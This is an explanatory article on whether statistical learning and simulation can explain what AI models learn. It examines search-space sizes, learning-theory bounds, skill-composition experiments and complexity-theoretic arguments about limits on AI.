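# Can statistics and simulation account for what AI systems learn? The dispute over search-space size and complexity limits

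## The claim and the terms it turns on

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. The programmer supplies a formula with many adjustable numbers (parameters) and a procedure that sets them. Almost everything now called artificial intelligence (AI) works this way, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The basic operation of these models is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text.

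Training means setting the parameters. In the usual method, gradient descent, a computer measures how far the program's outputs are from the desired ones on a batch of examples, calculates which direction of change in each parameter would shrink the error, moves every parameter a small step that way, and repeats. Gradient descent never tries every possible setting, as exhaustive search would. The result is tested for generalisation, which is correct performance on cases that were not in the training data.

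Some people say that machine learning is only statistics and simulation. Others reply that the spaces of possible inputs, solutions and programs are far too large for statistics and simulation to solve certain problems. Some of them cite complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires, as proof. Much of this argument arises because people use "statistics", "simulation" and "space" to mean different things.

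### Statistics and simulation

In the narrow sense, statistics means storing how often things occurred together in the data and reproducing those frequencies. An n-gram model does this with text by counting which words followed each short run of words, usually five or fewer, and predicting the next word from those counts. If "the cat sat on the" appeared 100 times and "mat" followed 60 times, the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6. If a run never appeared in the data, the model has no count for it and has to fall back on a shorter one.

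In the broad sense, statistics means fitting any model to samples so that it predicts new samples well. The linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of AI, uses a similarly broad definition. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) describes statistical approaches as algorithms that extract patterns from training data and use them to produce outputs for new inputs. This definition doesn't limit what a pattern can be. It covers a table of word counts, and it would also cover a set of parameters that performs column addition, digit by digit with carrying, if gradient descent found one from examples of sums. Calling a system statistical in the broad sense therefore describes where its parameters came from and leaves open what it computes.

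For a scientist, simulation means running a model of a process forward, either to generate data or to try out choices. In an example from cosmology in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), physicists put the equations of general relativity into a simulator, change a value such as the density of mass, and check whether the resulting universe has galaxies like the real ones. A whole universe is too big to simulate from the equations, but researchers can train a neural network on detailed simulations of a small cube of space. The network learns what tends to happen inside the cube, which is statistics in the broad sense, and researchers can then use it in place of the equations as a faster simulator at a larger scale.

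In everyday use, "simulation" can also mean imitation. Bender uses it this way when she writes that passing the Turing test (holding a typed conversation that a judge cannot tell from a human one) takes only the ability to simulate conversation. Her example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 chatbot, which turned "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" by swapping pronouns and adding stock phrases. Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room while she used it. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, but it had no model of a psychotherapist, or of anything else, that it could run forward. It matters which meaning someone intends by "AI is just simulation", because a good imitation of a weather forecaster may be worthless, unlike a good simulation of the weather.

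### "Merely" and "enough"

The claim that statistics and simulation account for what AI systems learn can mean two things. It can describe existing systems as merely statistics and simulation, or it can mean that statistics and simulation are enough to produce whatever ability is in question. The second is a claim about what is possible, and it is the one that the objection from large search spaces disputes.

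A person can hold either claim without the other. Judea Pearl held in 2018 that machine learning was merely statistics and that statistics was not enough. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, seems to have accepted both claims when he wrote in 2022 that he was a "stochastic parrot" and so was the reader, though he was probably half joking.

The plausibility of the claims depends almost entirely on what "statistics" means. In the broad sense, "merely" is close to true by definition for anything produced by gradient descent, and "enough" is the interesting claim. In the narrow sense of replaying frequencies, "enough" is plainly false for many tasks, and whether "merely" is true of today's systems is a question for experiment. It is a mistake to establish "merely" in the broad sense and then draw conclusions that would follow only from the narrow one.

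### Who holds what

Pearl is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the 2011 Turing Award, largely for methods that let machines reason with probabilities. His best-known remark on this subject is that the achievements of deep learning "amount to just curve fitting" (*To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Quanta Magazine, 2018). In the same interview he said he was very impressed, because nobody had expected curve fitting to solve so many problems.

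The remark rests on a mathematical point about three levels of questions, which Pearl (2018) sets out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*. Association concerns what can be inferred about one thing from observing another, written P(y|x), the probability of y among the cases where x occurred. Intervention concerns what happens if somebody acts, written P(y|do(x)). Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case had things gone differently. In general, information from one level is not enough to answer questions at a higher one.

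For example, suppose group A makes up half the population but 80% of the people who take a drug. Among those who take it, 90% of group A and 50% of everyone else recover. What would the recovery rate be if the whole population took it?

- If group A is the young, and youth affects both who takes the drug and who recovers, the right method is to average over the whole population: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70%. In Pearl's notation this is the sum over z of P(y|x,z)P(z).
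- If group A is people with low blood pressure, and the drug itself lowers blood pressure on the way to curing them, that correction is a mistake. Assuming nothing else affects both drug-taking and recovery, the right answer is the plain rate among those who took it: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%.

The two causal stories are compatible with exactly the same tables of data, so more data of the same kind would not help tell them apart. That requires knowledge of what causes what, or an experiment. Pearl's point is about the kind of information the data contain, not the size of a search space.

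Pearl has since changed part of his view. In an interview with his co-author, Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, he said that the restrictions no longer hold for language models, because their data are text, which may contain causal information that people wrote down. After some prompting, ChatGPT had given him an "A+" answer to a counterfactual puzzle about a firing squad. He placed reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions and learns from the results, at "level one and three-fourths". But he also held that ChatGPT had no causal model and would not apply the firing-squad reasoning to a problem about inoculation with the same structure. He reported no test of this prediction. He still has doubts about language models in general. The topics of his conversation with Sam Harris in January 2026, Harris (2026), *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, included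 why they will not lead to artificial general intelligence.

*Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) replies directly to Pearl from the "enough" side. It argues that ordinary probability theory can express causal questions as long as the model represents the intervention as well as the passive observations. On its reading, Pearl's warnings about the "statistical mode" make sense if "statistical" means "observational". The paper mostly agrees with Pearl about the mathematics and disagrees about what "statistical" means, though some critics see it as a refutation.

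Bender's position is a "merely" claim in the narrow sense. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities and without reference to meaning. They argue that because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener, the output cannot rest on any intention to communicate or any model of the world. Bender maintains this view in her 2026 article and adds that claims about "reasoning" extrapolate from a finite set of tests. Based on the addition example, I think the weak step is the inference from what the data lack to what the trained network lacks.

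 A network could in principle come to represent something that its examples only reflect, and whether one does is a question for experiments.

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was chief AI scientist at Meta. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left to build "world models" at a startup, AMI, and that he regards large language models as a dead end. A world model, in LeCun's sense, predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action. A system that has one can try out sequences of actions internally and pick one that leads to its goal. This is simulation in the scientist's sense, with a simulator that the system learned from data, so LeCun objects to one way of doing statistics and simulation, not to the whole approach.

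Part of LeCun's case concerns the size of a space of possibilities. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite. A video model can't do the same for every possible next frame because there are too many to list. Even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 dots has 2^10,000 possible versions, about 10^3,010. LeCun proposes predicting an abstract summary of the next frame that leaves out the unpredictable details. He also points out that a pure language model does no search, while some newer systems generate many candidate answers and use a separate network to select the best.

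In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. LeCun responded that cars still cannot drive themselves under all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). One reader replied that the 17-year-old had had 17 years of training. Both remarks are about sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs, not about whether learning is possible at all.

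Of these four, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, most clearly defends the view that statistics and simulation are enough. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he describes training as a large computation done in advance. It produces a model of which options are plausible, so a search can skip nearly all the others. He suspects that this approach works for most natural systems.

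### Inputs, solutions and rules

"The space is too large" can refer to three different spaces. Take a clinic that asks each patient ten yes/no questions.

The input space is the set of all possible cases. A questionnaire with ten yes/no questions can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 possible patients.

The solution space is the set of candidate answers to one case. If the doctor may prescribe any combination of 20 drugs, the solution space for each patient contains 2^20 combinations, a little over a million.

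The space of rules, or programs, is the set of all ways of assigning answers to cases. A rule has to give an answer for each of the 1,024 possible patients, so even if the only answers are "ill" and "well", there are 2^1,024 rules, or about 10^308. Ten more questions would raise the number of possible patients to about a million and the number of rules to 2 to the power of about a million, which has more than 300,000 digits.

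A learner's hypothesis space contains only the rules it could end up with, which need not be all 2^1,024 possible rules. A network with 50 parameters of 16 bits each has at most 2^800 settings, so it can express only a tiny fraction of them. Among the rules it can express that fit the training data, its design and training method favour some over others. This preference is its inductive bias.

The large numbers in the dispute are sizes of different spaces. Hassabis mentions 10^170 possible positions in the board game Go and 10^300 possible shapes for an average protein. The Go positions are inputs, the situations in which a player might have to choose a move, while the protein shapes are candidate solutions for a single molecule. Neither figure is a count of rules or of the examples a learner would need.

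### The terms from complexity theory

Complexity theorists study how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A problem is tractable, and belongs to the class P, if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the time grows as a fixed power of the input size n. Exponential functions grow much faster than polynomial ones. When n is 100, n^3 is a million and 2^n is about 10^30.

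NP is the class of yes/no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. One example is whether there is a round trip through 20 given cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Checking a proposed route only requires adding up the distances, but finding a short enough one is harder because there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem is tractable only if P = NP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

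These classes describe the worst case, meaning the hardest inputs of each size. Average-case results concern inputs drawn from a specified distribution. A delivery company, for example, wants short routes on real road maps, so a theorem about the hardest possible map may have little to do with its problem.

### Five kinds of sceptical argument

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto uses this vocabulary to sort arguments against language models into five kinds, according to the obstacle that supposedly keeps a language model from human-level language. Guerzhoy has published a rebuttal of one of these arguments, but the scheme is useful whichever side one takes, because each kind of claim needs a different kind of proof.

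| Obstacle | Claim | What a proof would have to establish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncomputable | No computer program can produce human-level language | People do something that no Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can do |
| Intractable | A program could do it, but not in any practical time | The time needed grows faster than any polynomial, on the inputs that people really handle |
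| Unlearnable | A fast program exists, but a language model cannot reach it from a feasible amount of data | A lower limit on the cost of learning human language in particular |
| Not representable | No setting of a language model's parameters would do it | Some part of human language lies beyond the architecture at any practical size |
| Category error | Producing language is not computation at all | Nothing mathematical; the case is philosophical |

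The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human thought is uncomputable. He bases this on Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The theorems are about formal systems, so applying them to human minds requires separate evidence that people reliably see truths no program could reach.

Guerzhoy cites the philosopher Jerry Fodor on intractability. Fodor argued that human-level thinking requires solving the frame problem, which means working out which of one's beliefs a new event leaves unchanged. The general problem is intractable, but people do not always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy reads Fodor as arguing only that human-level language *may* be intractable.

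Iris van Rooij and colleagues make the most explicit claim of unlearnability. In 2024 they published what they presented as a proof, which Guerzhoy has rebutted.

Guerzhoy places the stochastic parrot in the category "not representable" because Bender, Gebru and colleagues so often compare language models to n-gram models. N-gram models do have a limit of this kind. They look back a fixed number of words, so they cannot add two arbitrary integers, because long enough numbers will not fit in the window. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a limit of this kind for single-layer perceptrons, an early type of neural network. Applying such a result to a modern language model would require showing that the model shares the restriction.

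The example of a category error comes from a 2020 paper in which Bender and Alexander Koller argued that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". They also made the testable prediction that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, and probably beyond any model that learns from text alone. The prediction failed when GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, learned simple arithmetic. This doesn't affect their claim about meaning, because no test performance could count against it.

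Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many of these arguments are about learnability, even when they sound stronger. One example is LeCun's objection that language models lack a world model. Mathematicians have shown that large enough neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, presumably including world models, so the objection is about whether training on text would produce one. The finding depends partly on Guerzhoy's convention of treating the claim that language models lack some mechanism as a claim about learnability by default.

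Guerzhoy puts Pearl in the same group, but Pearl's argument fits poorly there. In Guerzhoy's table, an unlearnability claim is about *feasible* amounts of data. Pearl argued in 2018 that no number of passive observations can determine the effects of an intervention. In the drug example above, even infinite observational data would be consistent with both 70% and 82%.

None of the arguments Guerzhoy formalises is close to a proof, because cognitive scientists cannot yet define human-level language precisely and worst-case theorems do not cover the average case. He also argues against relying on P ≠ NP here at all. A physical process on Earth produced creatures that speak, so if producing them is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument is weaker than it looks, because intractability describes how the computation required grows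 as a problem gets larger, whereas evolution had to succeed only once, at one problem size, and had billions of years to do it.

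## What the size of a search space shows

Some versions of the objection rely on counting rather than complexity theory. There are often so many possible inputs, solutions or programs that no machine could store an answer for each one or try them all. Whether the size of the space also limits learning depends on how many examples a learner needs, and that number can grow far more slowly than the space does.

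### Tables of stored answers

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that could pass an hour-long Turing test only by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep those in which the second person's replies make sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, it looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on. Block thought this machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer had thought of every clever remark in it.

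Block counted the entries himself. He started from an estimate that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, supposed (arbitrarily, as he admitted) that 10^15 of them make sense, and assumed that an hour's conversation has 100 sentences. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. A smaller version stores only one reply to each thing the judge might say, but with 50 sentences from the judge it still needs about 10^750 entries. Block wanted to refute a definition of intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, and for that the machine only has to be logically possible. But no actual chatbot works this way, because the table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

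The table would also need a source for its replies. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a computer could generate the entries automatically from an intelligent program, and the table might then be just an optimised version of that program. Statistics in the narrow sense has no such program to generate the entries, so they have to come from recorded text, which contains almost none of the 10^1500 conversations.

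*Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), by the computer scientist Hector Levesque, describes a task whose possible inputs can be counted exactly. A person who can't add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. A book in the room has ten billion chapters, one for each possible first number. Each chapter has ten billion sections, one for each possible second number, and so on for twenty levels. The person follows the list through the levels and copies out the sum printed at the last one. The book needs (10^10)^20 = 10^200 entries. A partial book is almost useless. If it had 10^20 entries, about the most that Levesque thought engineers could store, the chance that it covers a random list would be 10^-180.

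A pamphlet can do the same job. It contains a 10-by-10 table of the sums of single digits and four short procedures:

1. Look up the sum of two digits.
2. Use step 1 to add a digit to a three-digit running total.
3. Use step 2 to add up a column of twenty digits.
4. Use step 3 on each column from right to left, carrying the surplus into the next.

With perhaps one more page, the pamphlet would handle lists of any length. Levesque argues that anyone who follows it is really adding. He also argues that any physically possible device that gets these sums right must take the numbers apart and work on the pieces, though it may use a table for some of the work. He would even count looking up the sums of whole ten-digit numbers, two at a time, as addition in base ten billion.

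The argument works only if the system has to cover the whole input space. Levesque concedes that a table could handle adding just two ten-digit numbers, and ordinary conversation is much more repetitive than random arithmetic. Block suggested that a modest set of stored conversations plus some of ELIZA's tricks might do as well as most people in a Turing test. To show that a real system isn't using a table, one therefore has to test the system on random inputs from a space that its data could not have covered.

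### Combinations that outnumber the training text

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) apply the counting argument to language models. They treat each passage of text as requiring several basic skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. A large body of text can contain examples of every skill but not of every combination. With 10,000 skills there are about 4 × 10^14 combinations of four, while Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 learned from about 2 × 10^12 words and pieces of words. A model that could handle even 10% of the combinations would have to handle many it had never seen.

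Arora and Goyal also give a reason to expect this ability. Language models' avoidable prediction errors fall at a fairly regular rate as the models grow. They derive from this that competence at combinations of skills should improve almost as fast as competence at single skills. The derivation assumes that texts combine skills at random. It also takes the improvement in prediction as given, so it doesn't explain why models generalise.

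Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Skill-Mix*. They chose 101 language skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing. For each question, they drew k skills and one topic at random and asked a chatbot to use them all in a passage of at most k − 1 sentences. One question asked for a passage about duelling that used a metaphor, everyday physics, a statistical syllogism and self-serving bias. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, wrote as a duellist who was as sure of winning as of gravity and would blame any defeat on uneven terrain. When the researchers tried some four-skill questions themselves, each took them more than seven minutes.

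GPT-4 also graded the passages, and the researchers spot-checked its grades. The table gives the share of combinations on which GPT-4 earned full marks in the best of three attempts. The stricter version leaves out 17 common skills and gives no credit for a skill that the passage mentions by name. The last column is the product of the team's upper estimates of how often the remaining skills and topics occur in RedPajama, a public collection of training text with up to 50 billion sentences.

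| Skills combined (k) | GPT-4, original version | GPT-4, stricter version | Estimated training passages per combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 23,000 |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 330 |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 5 |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | 0.001 |

The training text would contain at most 7% of the five-skill combinations, and GPT-4 succeeded on 12%, so more than a third of its successes were new even if it succeeded on every combination it had seen. At six skills, nearly all its successes were new. This argument depends on the skills being rare. Five of the 101 skills and a topic can be chosen in 7.9 billion ways, which is fewer than the number of sentences in RedPajama, so the raw count alone would not have shown that any successes were new.

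The estimate could be wrong because it assumes that skills occur independently of each other, which the team checked only for pairs, and because GPT-4's training text, which OpenAI has not published, may have been much larger than RedPajama. A large error would undermine the result for five skills but not the result for six, where most of the successes would still be new even if the combinations were 40 times as common as estimated. But removing the common skills should leave only about a third of the original 100 combinations, so 8% is probably just two or three passages. A sceptic could also point out that the stricter score drops from 48% to 12% just where the expected number of training passages falls below one, though the drop could also occur because each added skill makes the task harder.

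Yu and colleagues define going beyond a "stochastic parrot" as correctly using combinations that were absent from the training text. Bender, Gebru and colleagues never denied that language models produce new sequences, which even an n-gram model does routinely. Skill-Mix provides evidence about correctness, since GPT-4 seems to have got some new combinations right. That is hard to explain if the model only replays whole passages.

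In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether smaller models could learn to combine skills. They trained Llama 2 13B on about 14,000 passages written by GPT-4. The passages that combined skills used two or three, all literary or rhetorical. They then tested the model on combinations of other kinds of skill, such as logic and theory of mind. Its success rate with three skills rose from 4% to 37%. Training on single-skill passages that covered every skill in the test raised it only to 5%. The model had apparently learned something about combining skills that carried over to new ones, although its success rate with five skills was still only 2%.

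Experiments from 2026 suggest that learning individual skills doesn't automatically give a model the ability to combine them. *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon and colleagues, 2026) taught a small Llama model two logical skills separately, each as a new "word" in its vocabulary, and the model could then use both in one passage. But the examples for each skill had often included other skills. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports much worse results with a similar method on models of up to 7 billion parameters. The skills were simple operations, such as shifting the digits of a number or editing a record. When a model had to apply two separately learned skills in one go, average accuracy was at most 7.6%, compared with 88% to 100% when it wrote down the result of the first skill before applying the second. Training a skill alongside a partner skill raised median accuracy to 98% on one model,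 but accuracy fell to 12.7% when the researchers swapped in another learned version of the same partner. The model had mostly learned to combine those two particular versions.

Related tests of larger and newer models use constraints on a text instead of skills. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models random sets of up to 12 constraints, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs, and checked the results with a program. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all its constraints more than half the time when given up to six, but not when given seven. For 12 of the 15 models, the limit was three constraints or fewer. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so small error rates compounded.

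Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, put more weight on conflicts between instructions. When they increased the number of instructions from one to twenty, the share that models followed fell from about 96% to between 20% and 60%. Some of that fall was unavoidable because, unlike Vasileva, they did not screen out impossible sets. For example, a reply in valid JSON (a data format) can't also have the headings that another instruction requires. Both tests measure how many requirements a model can meet at once, but neither estimates how often its combinations occur in training data, so they don't show whether the model has seen a given combination before.

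### How many examples a large space costs

A learner has to settle on one rule from its hypothesis space, which may be far larger than any table. It is natural to suppose that this takes an impossible amount of data, but a basic theorem of learning theory shows otherwise. For a finite hypothesis space H, it is enough to have

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

- m is the number of training examples.
- ε (epsilon) is the error rate that one is willing to accept on new cases.
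- |H| is the number of rules in the hypothesis space, and ln is the natural logarithm.
- δ (delta) is the accepted risk that the training examples are so unrepresentative that the guarantee fails.

In the proof, a rule is bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε, and m examples in a row with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives the bound. With that many examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits the data is wrong on at most a fraction ε of cases.

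Now let H be all programs of exactly one million bits, about the size of a small image file, and set ε = δ = 0.01. There are 2^1,000,000 such programs, so ln|H| is about 693,147, and ln(1/δ) is about 4.6. The bound is 100 × 693,152, or about 69 million examples. That is a lot for a clinic but not for a company that trains on web text. Exhaustive search, however, is infeasible. A computer that had tested 10^18 programs a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10^36 of the roughly 10^301,030 programs.

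The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of programs. Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs but adds only about 69 examples, because each example can eliminate a share of all the bad programs at once. Learning therefore takes little data even when there are too many programs to try them all.

The guarantee holds only if some program in H fits all the examples and the learner finds one that does. Finding one can be very hard even when the data are sufficient. The examples must also be independent and come from the same distribution as the later cases. This last condition fails when the test consists of combinations that were missing from training. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image models lost between 27% and 95% of their accuracy on unseen combinations of familiar features. More data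 of the same kind was not enough to fix this, but a greater variety of combinations helped.

With enough variety in its training tasks, a model can also learn to handle combinations it hasn't seen. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) considers tasks made of T steps with D options for each step, and proves that training on roughly D tasks, up to logarithmic factors, can be enough to generalize to all D^T. With ten options and six steps, there are a million possible tasks. The result depends on the tasks having this step-by-step form, and it can fail if the training tasks are chosen adversarially.

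If H contains every possible rule, the bound becomes useless. For a clinic that asks 20 yes/no questions, it requires 73 million examples, about 69 times the number of possible patients. With no restriction on the rules, knowing some patients' labels doesn't help predict another's, so the learner can do no better than record each label in a table.

### Bounds for real networks

The finite-class bound is also far too loose for a neural network if one counts every setting of its parameters. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, or about 2 billion bits at 16 bits each. OpenWebText, a public imitation of its training data, has about 8 million documents. If each document counts as one example, the formula's upper limit on the error rate is about 17,000%. The formula also applies only to rules that fit the training data perfectly, and no language model predicts every next word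 correctly. With these numbers, the limit from the version of the theorem that allows for training errors is also above 100%.

A better method is to count the bits needed to describe the rule the learner found. Before looking at the data, one fixes a code that gives every possible rule a description, and assigns a larger share of the risk δ to rules with shorter descriptions. In the bound, the length of the chosen rule's description then replaces the logarithm of the size of the whole space. A huge network that compresses to a small file therefore gets nearly the same guarantee as a rule from a small hypothesis space.

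Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues used this method in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) to obtain the first meaningful guarantees for pretrained language models. They restricted training so that the changes to the parameters would compress extremely well, and got bounds better than random guessing for models with nearly a billion parameters, but the restricted models wrote poor text. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi and colleagues counted tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of whole documents. This gave them far more data points, so they could compress less harshly and get meaningful bounds for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Their guarantee covers how well the model would predict freshly drawn next tokens in contexts from the training set. It is evidence against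 pure memorisation of which token came next, but it doesn't cover new kinds of problem.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University, who worked on both papers, concludes more generally that a learner can have an enormous hypothesis space and still generalise, as long as it prefers simpler rules among those that fit. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how much data a network needs. The bounds show that a particular trained network is simple enough to generalise, but they don't explain how gradient descent found it.

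### No free lunch

All of this relies on the learner favouring some rules over others. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems from the 1990s cover the case where no preference is better than any other. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises them as showing that all learning algorithms perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely.

Suppose a learner knows the right answer for 1,000 of the 1,024 possible patients in the clinic with ten yes/no questions. There are 2^24, or about 17 million, ways to label the other 24, and all of them fit the data. Each unseen patient is "ill" in exactly half of those labellings and "well" in the other half, so any prediction is right half the time on average over the labellings. The theorem covers every learner, including neural networks and experienced doctors, so it can't be a reason to think that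 people can learn things that machines cannot.

The uniform average gives most of its weight to rules without any pattern. Listing the answers for the 1,024 patients takes 1,024 bits. There are fewer than 2^924 programs shorter than 924 bits, so fewer than one in 2^100 of the possible rules (about one in 10^30) has a program more than 100 bits shorter than the list. Nearly all the others look like the results of coin flips, and nobody could have learned medicine if illness followed a rule like that.

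Micah Goldblum, Marc Finzi and colleagues make this reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023). They argue that real data have much lower Kolmogorov complexity than uniformly random data, meaning that much shorter programs can produce them, and that neural networks are also biased toward simplicity. In their experiments, networks designed for images could compress unrelated tables of data, and language models gave higher probability to simple sequences even with random parameters. This one bias may therefore help with many different problems, though some of the apparent simplicity of real data could come from selection, since people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern.

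A preference for simplicity can still mislead. Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues (2021), in *A Simplicity Bubble Problem in Formal-Theoretic Learning Systems*, proved that for every learning algorithm, some large datasets would deceive it, even if the process that generates data favours simple datasets. The algorithm finds a simple model that passes all its tests, but the true source is more complex, and new data depart from the model's predictions. The size at which the theorem guarantees such a dataset depends on the Busy Beaver function, which eventually outgrows every function a computer can calculate. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect this failure in datasets of the size people can collect.

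## Whether NP-hard problems set a limit on AI

A machine can have all the data it needs and still lack the time to compute an answer. Many useful problems are NP-hard, including planning delivery routes, drawing up timetables and finding the best possible parameters for a neural network. Some people conclude from this that no machine will ever do much better than humans at tasks that require intelligence.

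### The argument

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, used this reasoning against the idea that an AI could redesign itself and become godlike almost overnight. He thought this was wrong "because most real-world problems don't scale linearly". One of his examples was the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities. He suspected that designing a mind was similar. If the difficulty grew with the square of the intelligence, he calculated, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. (He seems to have reasoned that twice the ability buys √2, or 1.4, times the intelligence, and 1.4 is 70% of 2.)

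Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote that theorists have proved that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers. He concluded that people who can push forward the boundary of such problems "need never fear for lack of work".

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, quotes both men and reconstructs the argument in eight steps:

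1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or similarly difficult.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent will therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger task brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. An AI that becomes the best agent will therefore make little difference.
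7. If each AI makes little difference, all of them together make little difference.
8. The arrival of intelligent machines will therefore make little difference.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows but considers each of the first five steps questionable or false. The first three matter most for the dispute over search spaces because they are about what a machine can solve, while the rest are about how much its solutions would be worth in the real world.

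### Worst cases and typical cases

The standard example of an NP-hard problem is 3-SAT. Its input is a list of clauses, each with at most three parts, such as "Anna works on Monday, or Ben works on Monday, or Carla doesn't work on Tuesday". The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. With n variables there are 2^n candidate solutions.

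Programs called SAT solvers routinely handle enormous formulas. A typical solver sets one variable and follows the consequences. If two parts of a clause are now false, the remaining part must be true, which may settle another clause. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it works out which choices caused it, adds a clause that forbids that combination, and backs up. Each new clause can rule out a huge number of candidates. One planner that Gwern cites, described by Jussi Rintanen in 2012, solved a satellite-scheduling problem with 19.9 million variables and 70 million clauses without backing up. That formula has about 10^6,000,000 candidate solutions.

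This is compatible with NP-hardness, which concerns the worst case. Even among random 3-SAT formulas, only some seem to be hard. Formulas with few clauses per variable almost always have a solution, and those with many almost never do. The hard formulas cluster around the boundary between the two, at roughly 4.3 clauses per variable.

The argument is stronger where people deliberately choose hard cases. Cryptographers do this when they generate keys, so methods that succeed on average cases elsewhere don't help a codebreaker. But a codebreaker can often solve a different problem instead. Gwern points out that the US National Security Agency has planted hardware in computers on their way to customers, stolen private keys and put back doors in software, none of which requires factoring a large number.

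### Exact and approximate answers

Gwern reports that researchers have found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 cities, a problem where the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. By 2007, they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. On a 1,000-kilometre trip, that would add at most 474 metres.

Researchers can tell how close a tour is to the best one without knowing the best one, by calculating a lower limit that no tour can beat. For example, every tour uses two links at each city, so its length is at least half the sum of the two shortest links at every city. Tighter versions of this calculation can bring the limit very close to the length of the best tour.

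Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes the search for the shortest tour of 24,978 places in Sweden. In March 2003, Keld Helsgaun found a tour 855,597 units long. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so any improvement would save less than 0.01%. They needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer, to prove that Helsgaun's tour was the shortest. A delivery company would therefore have lost nothing by using it fourteen months earlier, before the proof was finished.

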